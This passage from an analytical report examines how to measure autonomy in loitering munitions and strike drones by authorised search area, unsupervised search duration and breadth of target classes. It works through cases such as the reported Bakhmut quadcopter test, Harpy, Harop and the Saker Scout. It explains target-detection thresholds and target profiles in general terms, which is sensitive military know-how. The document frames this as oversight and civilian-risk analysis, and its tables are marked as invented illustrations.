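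Overlap, terrain and missed detections affect the results differently. The table shows the same 10-minute flight over the same box under invented conditions.

| Condition | Ground actually covered | Chance of detecting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tracks, no overlap, perfect sensor | 3.7 km² | 37% |
| Random path, perfect sensor | 3.1 km² on average | 31% |
| Circling over the same 1 km² | 1 km² | 10% |
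| Random path, trees hide a third of the ground | 2.0 km² on average | 20% |
| Random path, software misses half the targets in view | 3.1 km² on average | 17% |

Overlap and trees reduce both the area covered and the chance of detection. Software that misses targets reduces only the chance of detection, because the sensor has still swept the ground. A drone can therefore cover a large area and find very little. None of these conditions changes the authorised area, which is 10 square kilometres in every row.

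Missed detections also make published widths ambiguous. Search planners use sweep width, which already allows for misses. By the Coast Guard's definition, a sensor that detects half of the objects in a 400-metre strip has a sweep width of 200 metres, the same as a sensor that detects everything in a 200-metre strip. Yet the first sensor covers twice as much ground. A manufacturer that advertises a "search width" of 200 metres could be describing either sensor.

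### Points, sites, roads and boxes

When a pilot has locked a drone onto one truck, the authorised area stays at zero even if the drone follows the truck for 2 kilometres.

The area around a named site is a slightly larger search area. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to drone experts and Ukrainian military officials, the drone's operators had programmed it to fly towards a particular petrol station. Once it got close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The size of the authorised area depends on how close it had to be. A circle with a radius of 50 metres around the station covers about 0.008 square kilometres, while a radius of 500 metres gives 0.79 square kilometres, a hundred times as much, and in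 a city would probably take in homes and other businesses.

The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, and the explosion killed people who were not its target. The authorised area limits where a drone may choose a target, but people outside that area can still be in danger.

A crew could also authorise a road corridor. A strip 10 kilometres long and 100 metres wide covers only 1 square kilometre, although it could pass through several villages. Navigation errors enlarge a narrow corridor proportionally more than a square box of similar size. If the drone's estimate of its position can be off by 100 metres in any direction, the area in which it might attack grows from 1 to about 3 square kilometres. The same error enlarges a square box of 10 square kilometres by only about 13%.

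The most general kind of search area is a box or other outline on a map. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone had relied on a human-drawn map to pick and strike its target. If the map marked where the drone could strike, whoever drew it knows the exact authorised area. Outsiders usually get only a place name. For example, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Crimea covers roughly 27,000 square kilometres, and the name alone doesn't show where within it any one drone could choose its target.

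Even an exact figure can mislead, because equal areas may contain very different things. A field of 0.1 square kilometres might contain one army truck, while a town street of the same area contains 80 parked vehicles, including delivery vans and an ambulance. A drone permitted to attack military trucks has hardly anything to classify in the field. In the street, its software may have to classify dozens of vehicles, and any error could lead it to attack the wrong one. For this reason, weapons researchers count attacks on wrong objects per square kilometre for a particular kind of terrain.

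The number of objects in an area also changes with the hour. A market road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of vans by eight. An entry for authorised area is much more useful if it also records the kind of ground, the time of day and, where possible, a rough count of the objects the software might consider.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The one-off Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported in June 2026 is the best-known case of drones said to have searched an area and killed people there. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relays his account that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about 10 minutes to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and chose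 their own targets. By his account, they had no link to their crews and sent back no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Aero Center took no part in the test, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Niles changes the account slightly when retelling it in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, where he writes that "the company" sent the piloted drones.

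Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in "this particular area" would be dead. If that is literally true, the list of permitted targets excluded almost nothing, and the boundary of the area was the main protection for anyone nearby, including Ukrainian soldiers. The size of the area is therefore the most important number, but the story does not include it.

The other details don't narrow down the area much. The outbound flight implies an average speed of 18 to 30 km/h. If the drones searched at that speed for 2 to 10 minutes, with swaths of 50 to 200 metres (both assumed), the ten of them could have covered 0.3 to 10 square kilometres without overlap. The authorised area could have been larger still. It is also unclear whether each drone had its own area or all ten shared one. If they shared a box of 2 square kilometres, for example, the authorised area would be 2 square kilometres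 rather than 20, even though the ground covered by each drone is added together.

The published accounts also leave out how long the drones could search, what they were to do if they found nothing, how the crews made sure that no civilians or Ukrainian troops were in the area, and how many of the ten drones hit anything.

Kokhanovskyy is the original source for all these articles, and no second source has confirmed the test. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako notes that Kyiv hasn't officially confirmed it and probably won't. The claim that the drones killed people is weaker than the claim that the test took place, because nobody saw the drones strike. People inferred from the bodies and the truck that the drones were responsible, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers in that part of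 the front.

The date is also uncertain. "About two years ago" points to mid-2024, the date Small Wars Journal gives, but SOFX also places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. One of the two descriptions must be loose or wrong. Until this is resolved, the entry should read "2023 or 2024", which is a wide margin because these drones change so quickly.

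### The American search munitions

By contrast, the search area of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American weapon of the 1990s and 2000s, is public, but the weapon never became operational. LOCAAS was a small munition with a laser radar, meant to search for mobile targets such as missile launchers and tanks and attack them by itself. *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, a briefing slide on the Federation of American Scientists website, dates the jet-powered version from 1997. In December 1998 the US Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin a contract of almost $33 million to design, build and test a prototype.

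FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* gives the powered version a search area of 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. Another slide on the FAS website gives 50 square kilometres per munition and lists a standoff distance of more than 100 kilometres. Both areas can be right if the smaller one allows for the flight to the search area. Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* gives a speed of 200 knots (370 km/h) and a flight time of about 30 minutes, enough for 185 kilometres. To cover 113 square kilometres over that distance, the munition needs a swath of about 610 metres. If it flies 100 kilometres to reach its search area, it has 85 left, and the same swath then covers 52 square kilometres.

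None of the sources offers this explanation, but the numbers fit it well. The swath is also plausible. In *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, a US Air Force thesis, Gillen (2001) puts the field of view of such munitions at around half a mile (800 metres) and explains that they normally fly half a mile apart to limit overlap.

Both published figures describe the munition's capability to cover ground, but the area a commander would have authorised depended on the mission. In Gillen's main example, a missile launcher fires and drives away, and the munitions have to search all the ground it could have reached. The thesis compares search areas of 25, 50 and 100 square kilometres. If the launcher can flee in any direction, the area grows with the square of the delay. At an assumed 40 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within about 140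 square kilometres after 10 minutes, and within about 560 after 20. The authorised area is large here because the information is old, and the software may be no better than that of a drone with a tiny search area.

A later LOCAAS flight shows how much the covered area can differ from the authorised area. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and searched for, identified and reported targets in a "planned mission search area", with an operator in the loop. With a swath of 610 metres, it could have covered up to about 45 square kilometres, but the authorised area was zero if the operator had to approve any attack.

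Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled, so its search areas remain design figures. Even so, they are a reason not to expect search area to rise steadily with each new generation. The drone with the 200-metre swath described at the start of this section would need about five hours to cover the 113 square kilometres that LOCAAS was meant to search in half an hour.

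## How long the search lasts

Search duration counts only the time in which a drone may pick a target itself. Manufacturers advertise how long the drone can fly, which is nearly always longer. For many loitering munitions, the search duration is zero because an operator chooses the target.

### Endurance, loiter time and search duration

Endurance is the total time a drone can stay in the air, and loiter time is how long it can circle after reaching its area. Search duration can be shorter than loiter time. If a drone can loiter for 40 minutes but its operator looks through the camera for the first 30 before switching on a search mode, the search can last at most 10 minutes.

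Published descriptions often confuse search time with total flight time. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* defines a munition's loiter as the time between launch and detonation, which is the whole flight. The manufacturer's brochure, Israel Aerospace Industries' *HAROP* (2025), advertises "a 9-hour endurance to seek targets in a designated area" without accounting for the time the drone takes to get there.

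The flight out can even use up all of a drone's endurance. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a range of 1,000 kilometres and an endurance of five hours for the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese drone that hunts radars. At 200 km/h, flying 1,000 kilometres takes five hours, so a Chien Hsiang at its maximum range would have no time left to search. At 400 kilometres, it would have three hours to search.

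A small difference in stated endurance can also make a large difference in search time. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) gives this electric drone an endurance of 1 hour, while the company's website gives at least 80 minutes. Both give a range of 100 kilometres. At an assumed 150 km/h, the drone needs 40 minutes to fly that far, which leaves 20 minutes for the search by the first figure and at least 40 by the second.

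Even this subtraction can overestimate loiter time. Voskuijl (2021), in *Performance analysis and design of loitering munitions*, calculates endurance for a drone that holds its altitude and flies at the fairly slow speed that keeps it airborne longest. A drone that hurries to its search area uses more battery or fuel per minute in transit than it does while loitering.

Janes reports that the Rotem Alpha, an Israeli quadcopter, can fly for 60 minutes but can also land and spend up to 24 hours watching for a target. It sends video to its operator throughout, so the operator may be doing the searching rather than the drone.

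### When a human does the choosing

In many loitering munitions, a human watches and makes the decisions throughout the flight. The British defence ministry's definition of a loitering munition, which Voskuijl adopts, requires that an operator see a live image of the target and control the exact time of the attack. Taken literally, this definition excludes Harpy, which Voskuijl names as one of the first loitering munitions.

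In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing a human to authorise each strike. Stop Killer Robots (2022), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, links this practice to uncertainty about when and where such weapons will strike and to the many civilians on the ground.

The search duration depends on whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it. If the software finds a truck and must wait for approval, the duration is zero, however long the software has been searching. If it may attack unless the operator objects, the whole search period counts, although the unsupervised time may still be close to zero. Advertisements that promise a "man in the loop" and an abort function can fit either arrangement.

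### How the planner's knowledge ages

Whoever approves a search relies on what they know about the area. Suppose a crew knows every vehicle in the area when the search begins. Vehicles that the crew didn't plan for then enter at random, two an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters during the search is

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

where r is the rate of arrivals and t is the search duration. The formula has the same form as the one for random search, with time in place of swept ground.

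The last column of the table adds an invented error rate. Its figures are for a drone that sees every newcomer, mistakes one in 20 for a target, and finds no real target first.

| Search duration | Average number of newcomers | Chance of at least one | Chance of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.01 | 1% | 0.06% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 98% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 16 | Over 99.9% | 55% |

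The same software is nearly harmless in a 20-second search but more likely than not to attack a newcomer in an 8-hour one. To keep the chance of any newcomer arriving below 5%, a crew could let the drone search for only about 92 seconds. But on a track with one vehicle a day, the chance would still be only 8% after two hours. A time limit is therefore a poor guide to risk unless the crew also knows how busy the area is.

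Real traffic does not fit the assumption of random arrivals. Vehicles often travel together. If they came in convoys of ten, one convoy every five hours on average, the hourly average would still be two, but the chance of an arrival in half an hour would fall from 63% to about 10%. When a convoy did come, the drone could misjudge ten vehicles at once. Traffic also varies with the time of day. If all 48 of the day's vehicles came within eight daytime hours, the chance of an arrival in half an hour would be 95% during those hours and zero at night. People also respond to the attack, for example by driving an ambulance to the site of an earlier strike.

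The calculation also assumes that the crew has just checked the area. Suppose instead that the last check was an hour before the search began, because the drone had a long way to fly, and that each vehicle stays for 10 minutes. There is then a 28% chance that an unplanned vehicle is already there when the search starts, and a 20-second search has a 29% chance of encountering one, rather than 1%. So it makes sense to record the age of the crew's information along with the search duration, especially for drones that fly far.

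### Harpy

According to SIPRI (2017), Israel developed Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which attacks on air-defence radars had played an important part. Hambling explains in *Loitering Munitions* that such radars are hard to hit because their crews normally leave them off until the last moment to avoid detection. A missile that arrives while the radar is off has no signal to home in on, but a drone that can circle for hours can wait for the crew to switch the radar on.

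Brookings gives about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation for the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, and 2.5 hours for the Harpy drone. If an average of two unplanned vehicles arrived each hour, the chance of at least one arriving would be 14% during the missile's flight and over 99% during the drone's.

A crew launches Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. According to SIPRI, it follows satellite navigation or a programmed route to a set area and switches on its radar seeker there. From then on, it dives on any radar signal that matches its library. Watts and Bode, citing the manufacturer's material, report that Harpy returns to its loiter pattern after an aborted dive. It then resumes its search, so one flight can include several searches and attempted attacks.

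If no radar switches on, what the Harpy does next depends on the version. Most loitering munitions cannot return to base, and SIPRI reports that these destroy themselves if they find no relevant target. The original Harpy presumably does the same. Watts and Bode write that the crew can program Harpy NG, a newer version that the company showed in 2016, to attack a secondary target or to ditch in a designated area. The choice of time limit matters more when there is a secondary target, because an unsuccessful search can then end in an attack on that target.

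Published endurance figures for Harpy range from 2.5 to 9 hours. Watts and Bode list 9 hours for Harpy, citing the manufacturer, and SIPRI gives the same number for Harpy NG. On a sales page, Palladyne AI advertises missions of up to 9 hours, which must include the flight to the area. The lower figure most likely belongs to the original drone and the higher one to Harpy NG, whose redesign increased its endurance. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises "extended loitering capability" but gives no number.

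Brookings also gives a travel distance of more than 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). If Harpy covers that distance in 2.5 hours, it flies at about 190 km/h, and the 2.5 hours covers the whole flight, not just the search. At that speed, Harpy would take just over an hour to reach an area 200 kilometres away, the range that Watts and Bode list. That would leave up to an hour and a half for the search with the lower endurance figure, and nearly 8 hours with the higher one.

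These figures describe what Harpy can do. Nobody has published the time limits its crews set, and Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. The manufacturer also developed a data link for choosing targets remotely, so some Harpys may have flown with a human in contact. Harpy's age is also slightly uncertain, since the 2025 brochure advertises over 40 years of field experience but SIPRI dates the first generation of loitering munitions to the late 1980s and early 1990s. By either account, a drone designed to search for hours without supervision has existed for more than three decades.

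Long searches are easier to justify for Harpy than for a drone that hunts trucks, because Harpy targets only radar emitters and a passing delivery van emits no radar signal. Harpy would not detect most of the newcomers in the table, but they could still be hurt if they parked next to a radar after the crew's last check.

### Harop and its operator

Harop, a later drone from the same company, can stay up about as long as Harpy but has a camera instead of a radar seeker. It flies itself to a holding area and circles there. The operator then sends it towards the target area, picks a target on the video image and orders the attack. The operator can still call off the attack during the dive. Brookings gives an endurance of 6 hours and the manufacturer gives 9, but the search duration is zero for either figure because an operator chooses the target.

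SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan used Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers, and that its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop. On camera, a bus carrying military volunteers may look just like one carrying commuters. Telling them apart takes information from outside the picture, which an operator can supply.

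SIPRI nevertheless counts Harop among only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously. It adds that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences, where the drone works much like a radar-homing missile. But the manufacturer's 2025 brochure for Harop lists only a camera seeker, and its current brochure for Mini Harpy describes that drone as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar seeker. If the brochures are accurate, the Harop now on sale cannot find radars by their signals. An earlier version may have been able to, so an entry for Harop should name the version and the operating mode.

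The choice of sensor explains much of the difference between these drones. Aviram (2025) writes in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* that radar seekers work without human involvement, while camera seekers need an operator until they lock on. Radars emit a signal that software could match in the 1980s. Picking a truck out of a camera image is much harder, and manufacturers long left it to people.

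### Drones that run on batteries

Small battery drones have much less time to search. SIPRI gives the American Switchblade a loiter time of 10 minutes, while Brookings gives it a flight time of about 15 minutes. Both can be right if the drone takes five minutes to reach the area. Batteries are heavy and don't get lighter as they drain, whereas an aircraft with a piston engine loses weight as it burns fuel. An operator chooses the Switchblade's target, so its search duration is zero however long it loiters.

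The same seems to be true of the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that became famous after United Nations experts linked it to a 2020 attack in Libya. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the experts offered no evidence that it had operated autonomously. The manufacturer later said that an operator must engage the target, and an engineer who worked on the drone confirmed this to CEPA.

The ten quadcopters that reportedly searched near Bakhmut took about 10 minutes to fly out. Assuming they could fly for 25 minutes in total, they could have searched for at most 15 minutes. An FPV drone with terminal homing doesn't search for targets.

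The table compares upper limits on search duration, using the distances and speeds above. It assumes that Mini Harpy is in its autonomous mode.

| Drone | Published endurance | Who picks the target | Upper limit on search duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, higher figure | 9 hours (Watts and Bode) | Software | Nearly 8 hours |
| Harpy, lower figure | 2.5 hours (Brookings) | Software | About 1.5 hours |
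| Mini Harpy | 60 or 80 minutes (IAI) | Software | 20 or 40 minutes |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | None; 25 minutes assumed | Software | 15 minutes |
| Harop | 6 hours (Brookings) or 9 hours (IAI) | Operator | Zero |
| Switchblade | About 15 minutes (Brookings) | Operator | Zero |

### Has autonomy steadily widened?

Search duration has not grown with each generation of drones, though many people describe autonomy in weapons as growing that way. Harpy is the oldest drone in the table and has the longest search, even using the lower figure for its endurance. The quadcopters near Bakhmut flew some three decades later and could probably search for only a fraction of that time.

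Armed forces have also turned away from long unsupervised searches. The United States, Germany and Britain all started work on loitering munitions that would attack autonomously, but none of the programmes got beyond research and development. SIPRI names technical problems and cost among the reasons, but also controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at all times. Most of the smaller loitering munitions that came after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had an operator.

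Bode and Watts still see a trend towards more autonomy, with good reason. They argue that longer range and flight time make it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will strike, and that operators who formally approve each attack may have little real control over it. An analysis published by the ICRC (2023) also found that the earliest loitering munitions mainly hunted radars, while later designs attack many kinds of object, and people. Both arguments can hold even if searches have not become longer. A 10-minute search for trucks in a town may depend more on the software than a 5-hour search for radars does.

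Large numbers of cheap drones complicate the comparison further. Ten drones that each search for 15 minutes spend as much time searching as one Harpy does in 2.5 hours. The crew's information ages by only 15 minutes if the drones all search at once, but by 2.5 hours if they search one after another and nobody checks the area in between. A record of such an operation should therefore give each drone's search time and the time from the crew's last check to the end of the last search.

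Search duration could also rise sharply without any change to the aircraft. Aviram expects better target recognition to make camera-guided munitions fully autonomous too. If Harop's manufacturer let target-recognition software make the choice instead of the operator, Harop's search duration could rise from zero to several hours in a single update, while its published endurance stayed at 9 hours.

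## The range of objects the drone may attack

Limits on area and time restrict where and for how long a drone can choose a target, but not what it can choose. Most published figures on that point count the kinds of object that a drone's software recognises. These counts can mislead because a drone may attack only some of the things it recognises, and because one label can cover anything from a single tank model to every vehicle on a road.

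### From a picture to a candidate target

Drones that find objects by camera usually rely on a detector, a neural network that learns from thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. According to *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026), training reduces wrong labels, badly placed boxes, and mistakes about whether a box contains an object, all at the same time. The trained detector turns a new picture into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

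A detector can assign only the labels it has learned. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) tests its detector on VisDrone, a public set of drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities, with 471,266 marked objects. The set has ten labels, including pedestrian, car, van, truck and bus. A detector trained only on these pictures has no label for a tank, so it will either miss the tank or mislabel it, perhaps as a truck.

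Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. Suppose a picture of a road produces a truck at 0.92, another truck at 0.71, a bus at 0.64 and a third truck at 0.38. A threshold of 0.6 removes the last box. If the drone may attack only trucks, the software removes the bus too, which leaves two candidate targets. A threshold of 0.3 would leave three, and the third could be a shed or a truck behind a tree. The drone has one target class in both cases, but more objects qualify as targets at the lower threshold.

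The score matches the chance that the label is right only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 boxes that score 0.9 are correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) points out that work on finding people in infrared drone pictures has aimed at accuracy without evaluating how reliable the confidence scores are. A manufacturer that advertises a 90% threshold has therefore not shown that nine out of ten attacks would hit the right kind of object.

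The bus in the example is on the recognition list but not on the attack list. The recognition list may be longer because the software needs to recognise buses in order to leave them alone, or because it only highlights objects for an operator. Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian-Estonian company, offers software that can detect more than 30 types of object, according to Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW*. This software analyses images and doesn't steer a weapon, so its attack list is empty. On a strike drone, the crew may also be able to switch off some classes for a mission, leaving only those it permits.

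### What a target profile lets in

In his target profiles paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, Richard Moyes contrasts an artillery crew, which picks a place and a time, with the user of a self-searching weapon, who picks a kind of thing to strike. The weapon strikes whatever produces a matching pattern of sensor data, and that pattern only approximates what the user has in mind.

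Landmines show how much more a weapon's target profile can include than its intended targets. An anti-personnel mine is intended for people, but its profile may be any weight above 10 kilograms, which also fits a goat. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but both tanks and tractors fit it. At the other extreme, Moyes describes a weapon that recognises the sounds of individual enemy ships, which few other things would match.

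The same comparison works for strike drones. The last column lists possible matches, and how often they occur depends on the software and the surroundings.

| Intended target | Pattern that triggers an attack | What else might match |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Radio signal similar to one in a stored library | A similar radar on the drone's own side |
| Tank | Shape in a camera picture | A wreck, a decoy or a friendly tank of the same model |
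| Army truck | Shape in a camera picture | A civilian truck of the same model |
| Soldier | Human shape or body heat | A civilian, a medic or a soldier who is surrendering |

Better software could reduce some of these mistakes, for instance by learning to tell a wreck from a working tank. But a camera image can't show who owns an unmarked truck. Moyes argues that the problem is even harder with people, because a fighter can become a protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Moyes also objects on moral grounds that such a weapon reduces people to data points, and would prefer a ban on profiles that represent people in any form.

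Some proposals would add profiles of things the weapon must not attack, such as ambulances. Moyes is sceptical of these too. The law presumes an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected objects makes civilians responsible for resembling something on it. Many types of vehicle can serve as ambulances, and their markings may be hard to see. Exceptions should therefore not reduce the count of target classes, so a drone that may attack "vehicles except ambulances" still has the class "vehicle".

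A target profile can also widen without adding a target class. Watts and Bode report that Harpy NG has a more sophisticated seeker than the original Harpy and detects a wider range of radar frequencies. Both versions attack radars, so a list of target classes would be the same for each, even though more radars can trigger an attack by Harpy NG.

### A better count of target classes

Suppose one drone may attack ten named tank models and another may attack anything classed as a "vehicle". Counting target labels gives 10 for the first drone and 1 for the second, even though the second may attack all ten tank models and every delivery van.

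It is more informative to place the labels in a tree, with the broadest at the top:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any object |
| 1 | Vehicle, person, building, radio transmitter |
| 2 | Truck, tank, car, petrol station, radar |
| 3 | A particular model of truck, tank or radar |

To classify a drone, an analyst first lists everything it may attack in one operating mode. The analyst then removes any label that a broader label on the list already covers, such as a truck model when "truck" is listed. If the remaining labels together make up a whole branch, the analyst replaces them with the branch's name. A drone that may attack cars, trucks, tanks, buses and every other type of vehicle therefore has the class "vehicle", however its maker divides vehicles into types. Finally, the analyst records the broadest level left on the list and the labels at that level.

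Two separate marks show whether the list includes people and whether it includes objects with ordinary civilian uses, because the level alone doesn't show either. For example, a petrol station and a tank are both at level 2, although only the petrol station has ordinary civilian uses.

For example, a road might have 100 vehicles on it: 2 tanks, 18 trucks and 80 civilian cars and vans. The army owns 6 of the trucks and civilians own the other 12. In the table, the drones recognize every vehicle correctly, and both tanks are models on the first drone's list.

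| The drone may attack | Labels | Broadest level | Ordinary civilian uses | Vehicles that match | Civilian vehicles among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tank models | 10 | 3 (model) | No | 2 | 0 |
| Trucks, plus three named truck models | 4 | 2 (truck) | Yes | 18 | 12 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 1 (vehicle) | Yes | 100 | 92 |

The number of labels falls from 10 to 1 while the number of matching vehicles rises from 2 to 100. None of the three lists includes people. If the maker added "person" to the first drone's list, the list would have 11 labels and a broadest level of 1. The list would still match only two of the vehicles, but the drone could also attack anyone walking along the road.

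The tree's levels aren't equally wide in every branch, and somebody has to decide where to put a label like "armoured vehicle", which is broader than "tank" but much narrower than "vehicle". An extra level between 1 and 2 would give that label a place. Entries are comparable only if everyone uses the same published tree. The broadest level also doesn't show how many classes a drone has, so the entry should name the labels as well. Two drones at level 2 may differ a lot if one attacks only tanks and the other attacks trucks, cars and petrol stations.

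A drone with only terminal homing has no target classes, and so no entry in the tree.

### Twenty-four loitering munitions

Watts and Bode's April 2023 catalogue is a good source on target classes in practice. It describes 24 loitering munitions from 10 countries, which at least 16 states had acquired. According to the companion report by Bode and Watts, they wanted weapons from established producers (eight are Israeli and four American), weapons from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included some that never entered service, and they left out Iranian drones such as the Shahed-136, partly because it was unclear whether these are loitering munitions. Because the 24 are a selection, percentages from the catalogue don't apply to loitering munitions in general.

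Watts and Bode drew their information from manufacturers' marketing material, defence ministries' publications, news outlets, earlier catalogues and open-source intelligence on social media. Where they could, they started with manufacturers and ministries, and native speakers helped them with Chinese and Russian material. Each entry lists a weapon's maker, users, range, endurance, launch method, sensors, warhead, variants, history and types of target. A three-part description of its automation covers how the weapon attacks, what its operator controls and how it flies. They marked a field "No Data Available" if they found nothing for it.

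Relying on manufacturers is a particular problem for this measure. Bode and Watts warn that companies may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy when selling it and play it down under scrutiny. In a post for the Red Cross, they give the example of the Kargu-2, whose maker advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the United Nations experts' report on Libya and stressed the operator's role afterwards.

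The catalogue and the two accompanying publications give these counts:

| Property | Weapons out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Mainly for attacking radars | 3 |
| Mainly for attacking tanks and armoured vehicles | 8 |
| Mainly for attacking soldiers and unarmoured vehicles | 13 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Advertised or described as having target or object recognition software | At least 8 |

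The first three rows add up to 24 because Watts and Bode put each weapon in one group by its main target. They are inconsistent about one weapon, the Polish Warmate. The catalogue lists it with the weapons against soldiers, which matches the counts of 8 weapons against armour and 13 against soldiers. A table in the report gives the same counts but names the Warmate among the weapons against armour, so it has nine names in that group and twelve in the other. The Warmate can carry either kind of warhead, which probably explains the inconsistency.

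In their Red Cross post, Bode and Watts write that 14 of the weapons have anti-personnel target profiles, but in the report, 14 is the number that can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal pieces to kill or injure people. Such a warhead isn't a target profile in Moyes's sense, because it determines what happens on impact rather than what sets off an attack. If an operator chooses every target, a drone with a fragmentation warhead has no target classes.

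The report lists five weapons both among the 14 with a fragmentation warhead and among the 8 with recognition software: the Alpagu, Drone 40, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA and Switchblade 300. Even for these, the catalogue doesn't show that the software recognises people, or that it may attack without approval. Drone 40's maker, for example, has promised that its systems will never acquire and attack a target without human authorisation.

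Armed forces use loitering munitions against a wider range of targets than the early radar hunters attacked, but this is much weaker evidence about which targets software may choose. According to the catalogue, for example, the Mini Harpy can attack transmitting radars autonomously with its radar seeker, while an operator guides attacks on other targets through the camera. Its promotional material shows attacks on ground vehicles as well as radars. The autonomous mode has one target class, at level 2, and the camera mode has none.

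### What makers have claimed since

The most widely repeated number of target classes is 64, for the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter that can carry 3 kilograms of explosives about 12 kilometres. The number's meaning seems to have changed as it was repeated, from types the drone can recognise to types it can attack. DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* cites a company spokesperson, who said that the software recognises some 64 types of "military object", including vehicles and other hardware. The Decoder also reports that the drone can identify 64 types. But DroneXL (2023) says it "can locate and attack up to 64 different types", and Curto News' *Ukraine's AI Drones Seek and Attack Without Human Supervision* also says it can find, identify and attack 64 types by itself.

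The spokesperson's version is safer to rely on because it comes most directly from the company and makes a weaker claim. It also fits the approval that Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 4 September 2023. Kyiv Post reported that the drone finds enemy equipment and sends the coordinates to command posts, where people decide what to do. But Saker confirmed to journalists that it was testing an autonomous mode on a small scale. So 64 is the claimed length of the recognition list, and the attack list in autonomous mode could be shorter.

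Even if the count of 64 is correct, it doesn't show how broad the classes are. They might be 64 models of armoured vehicle and artillery, all at level 3, or they might include a class as broad as "truck". The Decoder reports that the drone attacks objects such as tanks and not people, although people may die in the explosion. A year later, *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) described Saker's software as able to identify Russian personnel too. If so, the recognition list had grown to include people, but that doesn't mean the drone is allowed to attack them.

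UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes The Fourth Law's TFL-1 homing module as having a green mode in which the pilot does the tracking, a red mode called "AI targeting" and a blue mode whose neural network specialises in armoured vehicles. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes TFL-1 as striking a target that the operator has selected, although the name "AI targeting" suggests that the drone picks its own. If the operator selects the target, the blue mode helps the drone to follow an armoured vehicle and adds no target class.

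Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026, according to LB.ua, that the AI on the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's venture, helps to pick out a specific target from a database, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. If it chooses from the database while flying without a pilot, each permitted entry is a target class. An outsider would need to know how many entries are permitted and how broad each one is.

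In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) reported finding Russian patents for automatically recognising military equipment. But the Molniya drone that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had apparently been trained to recognise gas tanks, so its entry needs the mark for objects with ordinary civilian uses.

Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans drones from fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed relaxing this. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, developers acknowledge that some systems can already attack soldiers without human input. Both reports can be true, since the ban concerns what is permitted and the developers were describing what is possible. The reported test near Bakhmut, one of the earliest known, would be an exception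 in actual use. If the drones in that test really were meant to kill everything they found, their entry would be level 0 with both marks set to yes, which is the broadest entry possible.

### Small images, fog and camouflage

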